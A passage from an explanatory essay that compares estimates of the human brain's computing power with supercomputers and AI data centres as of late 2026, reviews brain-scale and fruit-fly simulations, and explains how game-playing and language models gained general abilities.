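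Simulating the brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10^11 neurons comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for the synapses. The upper figure is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from the 1950s that describes the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane and takes about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond. A simpler "integrate-and-fire" model, which only adds up inputs until they reach a threshold, needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. Including firing as well as synapses at most doubles the total, which makes little difference when the range covers four powers of ten.

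The rest of the calculation is less certain. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning probably falls in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He also thinks that hormones, gases, electric fields and the brain's non-neuronal cells add little to the total, even if they matter to thought, because their signals are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Nobody can check these judgements properly yet, because neuroscientists cannot record all the inputs to a neuron in a living animal and don't know what task most circuits perform. Better recordings might not be enough. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, and could not work out how it processes information, even though they could observe and alter every part of it.

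Experts therefore start from different assumptions. Some accept a simple model until somebody shows that it leaves out something important, while others assume that all the biological detail matters unless proven otherwise. Carlsmith's range is much easier for the first group to accept.

### Every spike or every millisecond

The method of counting can matter as much as the biology. Carlsmith charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every tick of a clock, whether or not anything has happened there. With a tick of one millisecond, the sum becomes

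10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 ticks a second = 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second.

That is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many events as before, because a typical synapse is idle for nearly all of those ticks. At 1 to 100 FLOP per update, the total is 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the same brain and the same synapse model. Zanichelli and colleagues note that clock-driven simulations typically update every 0.1 milliseconds, which increases the computation another tenfold.

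Most of this extra computation looks avoidable, because a synapse whose strength isn't changing needs no calculation between spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven programs, which calculate only when a spike occurs, could reduce the computation needed to emulate a brain by a few powers of ten. The reduction is smaller in dense networks with many spikes, because keeping track of the events also takes computation. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to simulate this way, since their voltages change continuously. Still, a thousandfold gap between two published estimates may reflect only a choice about how to write the program.

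### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's functional method avoids most of the cellular detail by taking a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measuring how much computation the computer uses, and scaling up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed its job was to detect edges and motion, estimated that a computer would need 10^9 calculations a second for this, and scaled up to 10^14 for the brain.

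The scaling factor is uncertain, because the brain exceeds the retina by different amounts in mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use. Carlsmith found factors from 10^3 to 10^6, which scale Moravec's retina estimate up to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, since it anticipates motion, adjusts to different lighting and can signal that something expected is missing. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells would need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, and the same scaling factors then give 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Together, the two sets of brain estimates span eight powers of ten. It is also unclear whether the newer networks need to be so large, since their designers wanted accurate predictions rather than a model that used as little computation as possible.

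Carlsmith's shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) makes another estimate from the visual cortex. It starts with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that sorting pictures takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. This puts the whole brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these two inputs "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The result offers some reassurance that the mechanistic range isn't far too low, but not much more.

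### Energy and communication

Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, suggests a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. At body temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. At 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erased eight bits, an ideal computer using the same power could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s.

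This is Carlsmith's limit method, which is less strict than it sounds because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and a computer can in theory work while erasing hardly any bits. The better reason to expect a figure below the limit is that cells waste energy. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the physical minimum. For reasons like this, several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that the brain's useful computation falls far short of the limit.

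Laughlin's result is also a reason to doubt one of the higher recent estimates. Ma and Guo (2025) estimate the brain's computing power at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, based on a theory that neurons work together in spherical groups. They cite as support for the theory that it would give the brain up to 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows, but this would leave almost no room for the waste that Laughlin measured. Their evidence comes from simulated groups of fewer than 1,000 neurons, some with only five or ten, so applying it to a whole brain is a large extrapolation.

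The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information around. A computer with fast processors and slow connections wastes its processors, so the speed of the connections is a rough guide to how much computation is useful. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network and estimated 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP for every such step. At the same ratio, the brain would do about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compared the brain's communication with that of a V100, a single graphics chip from 2017, and found the brain about equal or somewhat worse. His comparison suggests that 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough. Neither calculation includes a reason why evolution would have produced the same balance between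 moving and processing information as chip designers choose. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation and used them mainly to encourage further work.

### Where the much larger figures come from

Ray Kurzweil's estimate uses the same ingredients as Carlsmith's mechanistic method. He assumed 10^14 connections, each of which resets in five milliseconds and so could act 200 times a second. That makes about 10^16 events a second, roughly a hundred times Carlsmith's maximum for the same number of connections, because Kurzweil used the fastest possible rate instead of the average. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he assumed 1,000 calculations per event, so a full emulation would need 10^19 calculations a second, but he thought 10^16 would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does without modelling all its parts.

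Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap has by far the widest range, because it estimates the computing power needed to copy the brain at many levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, but the roadmap's figure for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules is even higher, at 10^43. The levels that participants in the roadmap's workshop favoured require from about 10^18 FLOP/s for spiking networks to 10^25 for the chemistry inside cells. Someone who only wants a machine with human abilities has no obvious reason to simulate that chemistry.

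Work on single neurons challenges Carlsmith's range more directly. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron would fire. A seven-layer network predicted this accurately, and if every neuron required that much computation, a whole brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. But the network was imitating another model, with random inputs, and its success doesn't show that a smaller network would fail. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues reached over 90% accuracy on a detailed model of a different cortical neuron by adding up its inputs and applying a single curve to the total. Neither group could test whether the remaining errors would matter to an animal, and the answer to Carlsmith's question depends on that.

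Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, arrived at a similar number by a different calculation. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, compared neurons step by step with the networks used for image recognition, and argued that a "technological singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, is unlikely this century. His main calculation is

One estimate puts the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, calculated as 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 time-steps a second × 10,000 synapses × 5 × (5 × 50) dendrite branches × 5.

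Dendrites are the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs, and they can produce small spikes of their own. The two fives allow for effects that last several time-steps, one for the synapses and one for the branches. Dettmers considered the total an underestimate because it leaves out, for example, changes in which genes a neuron uses.

Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, objected to the multiplication. Multiplying synapses by branches implies a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, but most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could work out the effect of each synapse, add up the effects on each branch, and then combine the branches. The number of calculations is then roughly the number of synapses plus the number of branches, which removes a factor of about 250. The two factors of five are also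 unnecessary, because a program can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it without revisiting every earlier step. Most synapses are also silent at any given moment, which removes about another factor of ten. Together these changes make the total about 50,000 times smaller.

Dividing 10^21 by 50,000 gives about 2 × 10^16, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat that as his own estimate, since he meant only to show that the case for 10^21 fails. The objection to pairing every synapse with every branch is convincing, but processes Dettmers left out could still require a lot of computing. On this point Byrnes relies more on intuition, arguing that biology is full of complexity that does no essential computing or that a programmer could replace with something simple. In a note added in December 2025, he withdrew some of the post's introductory remarks on neuroscience but was more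 confident than ever in his criticism of the calculation.

Recent papers have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question "has no canonical answer". Both papers take their figures from earlier reviews, so their rough agreement with Carlsmith does not independently support his estimate.

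### The supercomputers of November 2026

The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations in the High Performance Linpack test. TOP500 (2026) announced its latest list on 16 November, with no change in the top ten since June. China's LineShine leads with 2.198 exaflops, followed by two American machines, El Capitan with 1.809 and Frontier with 1.353. The table divides LineShine's speed by some of the estimates above. Its last column gives the time LineShine would need to work through one second of brain activity if arithmetic were the only limit.

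| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Basis | LineShine's speed ÷ estimate | Time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | about 2,200 | 0.0005 seconds |
| 10^17 | Top of the mechanistic range | about 22 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10^21 | Dettmers; Carlsmith's "unlikely to need more" | about 0.002 | 7.6 minutes |
| 10^30 | Top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give | about 2 × 10^−12 | 14,000 years |

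The comparison slightly understates the computers' power, because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Evidence on synapses suggests that the brain needs far less precision. One study that Carlsmith cites found that the strength of a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Chips can do low-precision arithmetic faster, since the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. On a related test that allows mixed precision, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops and LineShine 7.92, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine gains less because it has no special low-precision processors.

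AI data centres also specialise in low precision, and most of them are not on the list. A machine is listed only if its owner runs the Linpack test and submits the result, and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) says that many owners don't, including China's national laboratories. Companies that sell AI services have little use for a 64-bit score, though some do submit one, such as Microsoft, whose Eagle is in seventh place. The November list has only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to AI companies taking most of the new hardware.

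The machines missing from the Top500 are much larger than the listed ones. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that, by the research group Epoch AI's count, the two biggest AI sites together have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the two sites have a combined theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A single H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate. The two sites together exceed Dettmers's figure, eleven years after he argued that computers would probably not reach it this century. However, he was writing about practical performance, which peak figures overstate.

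### Memory, connections and power

Brain-like computations are usually limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic. In Carlsmith's simple model, a spike that reaches a synapse requires one addition, but the computer must first fetch the synapse's strength from memory. It must also send the spike to thousands of other neurons, many of them on different chips, at irregular times, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Ordinary AI programs have less of this problem because they can process many inputs at once and reuse each weight they fetch.

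TOP500 also publishes results from HPCG, a test that depends more on memory and the movement of data. LineShine leads that ranking too, with 22 petaflops (2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s), which is 1% of its Linpack speed. HPCG is probably a better guide than Linpack to how fast a machine could run a brain simulation. At its HPCG speed, LineShine would still be 22 times faster than Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would no longer reach 10^17.

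Processing speed has grown faster than memory speed for decades, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the rate at which chips can read memory and 1.4-fold for the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many operations a second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would hold 10^15 synapses at one byte each, but not at ten. In runs of the human-scale model described in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), memory determined how many neurons fit on each chip, and the chips worked far below their peak speed.

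Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy. His figures therefore cannot show that any particular machine could do what a brain does, even if he is right about how much arithmetic is required.

Brains use far less power than supercomputers. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, about two million times as much as a brain. The brain's advantage in efficiency depends on the estimate of its computing power. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain does about 1,000 times as much arithmetic per watt as LineShine. At 10^13 the advantage is only tenfold, and at 10^17 it is about 100,000-fold. Part of the gap arises because LineShine's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more energy than low-precision arithmetic. An H100 draws up to 700 watts for its 10^15 low-precision operations a second, or 35 times the power of a brain, before counting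 the rest of the computer and its cooling. Power affects the cost of running a machine more than whether anyone can build it, and the owners of supercomputers already pay for tens of megawatts.

### What is enough and what is necessary

Carlsmith explains the limits of his approach by imagining someone who wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and counting the bricks in the old bridge won't reveal how many fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks would do the same job. There is no definite answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equal" to, and Carlsmith thinks the same is true of how many FLOP/s the brain is equal to.

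A machine may well need less computation than the brain, because evolution worked under the limits that Kokotajlo described and could never start again from scratch. Byrnes gives the example of the circuits that produce regular rhythms in animals. They have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a regular rhythm with a sine function in one line of code. Christiano, however, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, an estimate of the brain's computation would also be close to the minimum needed.

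A good estimate of how much computing power is enough for human-level AI can show that hardware is not the obstacle. Showing that human-level AI is out of reach would take a lower limit on the power needed, and none of Carlsmith's four methods gives one. Dettmers's conclusion lacked such a limit even before Byrnes criticised the arithmetic. If 10^21 were a reliable figure for the brain's own way of working, a machine might still do the same tasks with much less.

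The estimates also don't show how to write the software. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, so if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a fast enough computer has existed for eighteen years, and for most of that time nobody knew what program to run on it. Training requires further computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

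## What happened when brain-sized simulations were run

Several teams have run models with tens of billions of neurons, and two of these models have as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes (separate computers) in the LineShine supercomputer and sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used.

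The speed is close to LineShine's result in the HPCG test, as expected for a job that mostly moves data. The average message in the simulation was only 357 bytes, but the network works best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. Because a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, they also had the computer send the data before the receiving neuron needed it.

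CerebroSim uses a "leaky" version of the integrate-and-fire neuron, in which the effect of each input fades. In the standard form, each neuron has a single voltage V, which changes according to

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I(t).

Here I(t) is the incoming current, R converts it into a voltage, V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly V leaks back to V₀. After each spike, V resets. The model leaves out the neuron's branches and nearly all of its chemistry.

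Nobody has a map of the synapses in a human brain, so Feng and colleagues generated the connections at random, using brain scans to set the probabilities. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two blocks. Within a block, the neurons followed a general plan of layers and cell types. The researchers used a random-number generator to choose which neurons to connect, how strongly, and with what delay.

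The connections never change, so the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its rules for a whole brain. Fixed random connections also save memory, because the program can regenerate a synapse from a formula when needed. In a test on 144 nodes, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the usual amount. A model with real wiring could not save memory this way, because no formula would regenerate its synapses.

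The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds. Feng and colleagues do not state how much biological time this covered or how long each time step was, so readers cannot tell how much slower than a brain the model ran. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from an area of cortex that handles touch. These neurons fire steadily in the normal version of the model and in irregular clusters in a version meant to represent epilepsy. The model had no task to perform. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

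### A model fitted to one author's brain

Two earlier projects had reached a similar scale. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, describes a 2022 simulation with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses that reproduced some of the rhythms of a resting brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. The model took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

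The neurons are again leaky integrate-and-fire units, and the connections are random within limits set by scans of one of the authors. Each neuron receives an average of 1,000 synapses, or 100 in the cerebellum, although a real neuron can have up to 10,000. The model has no delays between neurons and does not learn.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with an author's brain. At rest, the simulated fMRI signal had a correlation of 0.93 with the real one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had already fitted the synapse strengths in each block to that same signal. They apparently fitted a version with 200 million neurons, then drew the strengths for the full model from the fitted distributions.

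In a second test, the author looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. Lu and colleagues adjusted the input to the model's primary visual area until activity there matched the author's scan, without giving the model the pictures themselves, and let the signals spread through the rest of the model. The correlation between the model's activity and the real brain's averaged 0.53, ranging from 0.35 in the brainstem to 0.79 in the cerebellum. They then used a formula fitted to the author's real brain activity and ratings to predict ratings from the model's activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, which accounts for about a third of their variation.

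The scan-based wiring therefore seems to carry signals to roughly the right places. But the simulated neurons did not have to recognise or judge anything, because the information about each picture came from a living brain and the formula turned the activity into a rating.

### A detailed mouse cortex and an untested human one

Another team used far fewer neurons and modelled each in much more detail. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with nearly 10 million neurons (9 million in the title of the research paper), 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The cell properties and wiring came from the Allen Institute's databases of mouse neurons and of pathways between brain regions. The pathway data show which regions connect but do not specify every synapse.

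The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments and took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond). He thinks a similar model of a macaque monkey's brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. He also stressed that a model that runs is not necessarily complete or accurate.

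The extra detail takes a great deal of computation. Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflops for the mouse simulation. If that figure and the 32 seconds describe the same run, the model used about 26 billion operations per neuron for each second of brain activity. At that rate, a model of 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to run as fast as a human brain, twice Dettmers's estimate. CerebroSim could include so many neurons because each was so simple, and nobody knows whether they leave out something that thinking requires.

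A full-sized model of the human cortex on JUPITER, the supercomputer at Germany's Jülich research centre, is still a projection. Futurism reported in January 2026 that a team had shown the machine could run a network matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons. But *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes no run on JUPITER. Its largest simulation used 1,024 graphics chips on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and had 230.4 million randomly connected neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses.

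The computing centre's rules did not allow a larger run, so Golosio and colleagues estimated what one would need. They had four processes each build its share of a much larger network, without building the rest or sending any spikes, and measured memory use and construction time. They calculated that all of Leonardo could hold about a tenth of the human cortex's connections, and that JUPITER could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. These estimates are about whether the network would fit, and give little indication of what it would do. Nobody appears to have published a full run on JUPITER since.

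### Fruit flies with real wiring

Fruit fly models are much smaller, but their wiring comes from a real brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) built one from a connectome with more than 125,000 neurons. Like CerebroSim, it uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so its success cannot come from more realistic cells.

When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire. The team confirmed this in live flies with optogenetics, which uses light to switch on chosen neurons. Activating the model's touch-sensing neurons produced activity in the small circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

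CerebroSim has over 600,000 times as many neurons, but this is much better evidence that a model works partly as a brain does. The evidence still covers only a few built-in responses. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, notes that modelers have to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits and how strong it is, because the wiring diagram shows neither. They usually predict whether a connection excites or inhibits from the chemical that the neuron probably releases, and estimate its strength by counting synapses. According to the review, these and other simplifications make the models' predictions more reliable for groups of neurons than for single cells.

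Eon Systems connected the Shiu model to a simulated body. Its chief executive announced the result on social media on 8 March 2026 in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling it a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026). The company's technical account, published two days later, neither repeats this figure nor explains how it was measured. According to that account, its staff chose by hand how activity in particular neurons affects the body's movements. Signals from a separate model of the fly's visual system enter the brain model, but the company calls them "decorative" because they hardly affect behaviour. An approaching object activates the brain model's escape neurons, but Eon had not yet connected that response to the body.

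Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues soon showed that a simulated body's ability to walk proves little about the brain model controlling it. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network might do as well in Eon's system. Preserving Hope adds that the same virtual body had already shown similar behaviour without any connectome. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who led the work on the original brain model, conceded that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

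In the worm experiment, Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon used neurons with known roles to switch trained movements on and off. Real circuits may therefore influence the fly's choice between feeding and grooming, even if they contribute almost nothing to its walk. Running Eon's system with a randomly rewired brain would help to settle this, but the company's account includes no such test.

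Eon also lacked a map of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presented a connectome of the brain and cord together. In it, the neurons controlling a part of the body respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part, forming local loops that longer circuits coordinate. A model of the brain alone leaves out many of these loops, so there is good reason to expect better fly models from the new map.

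### What the large runs tested

CerebroSim and the model by Lu and colleagues show that today's computers can hold and update as many simple model neurons as there are neurons in a human brain. Neither run produced intelligent behaviour, so intelligence requires more than a computer of that size.

But these runs provide almost no evidence against whole brain emulation, because both its supporters and its critics would have expected them not to think. A person's knowledge is probably stored largely in the pattern and strengths of their synapses, and in the human-sized models these are random. The models also have no way to learn better connections, and no body or senses to learn through. Similarly, if someone replaced a language model's trained weights with random numbers of about the same size, it would do just as much arithmetic for each word but write nonsense.

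Slowness would not have prevented intelligence either. A faithful emulation running 65 times slower than a brain could have the same thoughts, but a minute of thinking would take it 65 minutes. Speed would matter much more if the model had to learn from experience, as a child does. Twenty years of experience would take 1,300 years, so a builder would need either a much faster computer or a copy of a brain that had already learned.

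### What an emulation would still need

Simulating a human brain first requires knowing how it is wired. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, according to Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026). That is less than two millionths of the number of synapses in CerebroSim. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first nematode connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, tracing 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to check.

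A wiring map would not give the strengths of the synapses, because electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine them. Researchers can try to infer the strengths from recordings of brain activity, but no one has yet recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even a complete recording might not determine the strengths, since different sets of them can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want more experiments that switch neurons on or off and measure how the rest of the network responds. They also want the wiring and the recordings to come from the same animal, which is still very rare.

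Even the right synaptic strengths would describe the brain at only one moment. Without plasticity, an emulation could not form lasting memories or meet Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" standard, which includes the ability to learn. Neuromodulators also matter, because they can make the same circuit respond differently when an animal is hungry, alert or ready to mate. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2013 commentary in which the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what information researchers would need beyond the wiring. Biologists mapped the nematode's 302 neurons in 1986, but models still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

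Researchers also have no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a model fly should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, even when it is doing nothing, rather than by its success at a task. One of its examples is the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. The first standard benchmarks now measure how well models predict future brain activity from past recordings and the brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues would add tests of behaviour and of the response when an experimenter disturbs particular neurons. They recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. In animals that small, researchers could learn which biological details a model can leave out before anyone pays to collect them for a human brain.

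## General abilities in systems that were not built as brains

The largest brain simulations had no task to perform, whereas the AI systems that companies sell in 2026 perform many, and nobody built them from measurements of a brain. These systems are therefore the most direct evidence that machine intelligence can arrive without copying the brain. They are weaker evidence about why this works, because nobody has varied how brain-like a leading system is while keeping its data and computing power fixed, and companies publish more about their successes than their failures.

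### Chess, Go and the bitter lesson

IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. It worked mainly by searching through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. During the match it examined an average of 126 million positions a second and scored them using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. A grandmaster considers perhaps a few positions a second. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors performed only about 10^10 FLOP/s, which is below every estimate of the brain's computing power given above, but that figure excludes the 480 special chips that did most of the searching.

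Go offers far more moves at each turn, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned to score positions for itself. Its neural network took in the board and produced a probability p for each move, along with a forecast v of the result. The program then used the network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which gave better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, with the result z equal to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training adjusted the network to reduce

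(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part penalises a wrong forecast, and the second penalises the network for disagreeing with its own search. As the network improved, so did the search it was learning from. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and knew only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

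In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept building their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper, eventually overtook it. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down, so engineers should build in only methods that can discover them. By this reasoning, adding the brain's known circuits by hand would also be building in knowledge, though borrowing its learning rule might not be.

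The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful methods still relied on plenty of human ingenuity in designing the networks and choosing the data. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that the human contribution "relocates" as systems learn more. Deep Blue also supports Brooks's point, because its designers chose the features it used. Sutton's pattern is a good reason to expect general methods to win where more computation helps, but it doesn't show how much computation a given ability will take.

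### Predicting the next word

Language models get their breadth from a very simple objective. During the main stage of training, the model reads a passage and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Over a text of N tokens, its loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose the training text contains "seven times eight is fifty-six", and "fifty-six" is one token. A model that has learned only that a number comes next might give each of 50 numbers, including the correct one, a probability of 2%. Its loss on that token is then −ln 0.02, or 3.91. If it has also learned that the answer must be even, it can rule out half the candidates, and the loss falls to 3.22. A model that can multiply might give the right answer 95%, for a loss of 0.05. Each training step raises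 the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability.

The training objective does not specify multiplication. A model could memorise a single calculation, but text contains so many that learning a procedure eventually lowers the loss further than memorising can. The same reasoning applies to grammar, translation and the plots of detective stories.

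Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. After a few solved examples in its input, the largest version got 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, so the answers were not simply copied from it. A version trained on the same objective, with about a thirteenth as many weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time.

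### Rewards for answers a computer can check

A model trained only on prediction will imitate a common mistake as readily as a correct answer. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a number or a program that must pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. If two of eight attempts are right and each earns 1 point, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training then makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and every token in the six failures less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

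In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could raise its experimental model R1-Zero's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. But Yang Yue and colleagues found later that year that models without this extra training could solve as many problems, or more, given hundreds of tries at each. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing abilities reliable. They studied fairly small models, so longer training on larger ones may well add new abilities.

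The term "back door" describes the training objective better than the intentions of the people who chose it. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, to improve machine translation, and training models to predict the next word turned out to give them skill in arithmetic, programming and much else. But OpenAI had named AGI as its goal in its 2018 charter, two years before GPT-3. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models directly in mathematics and programming.

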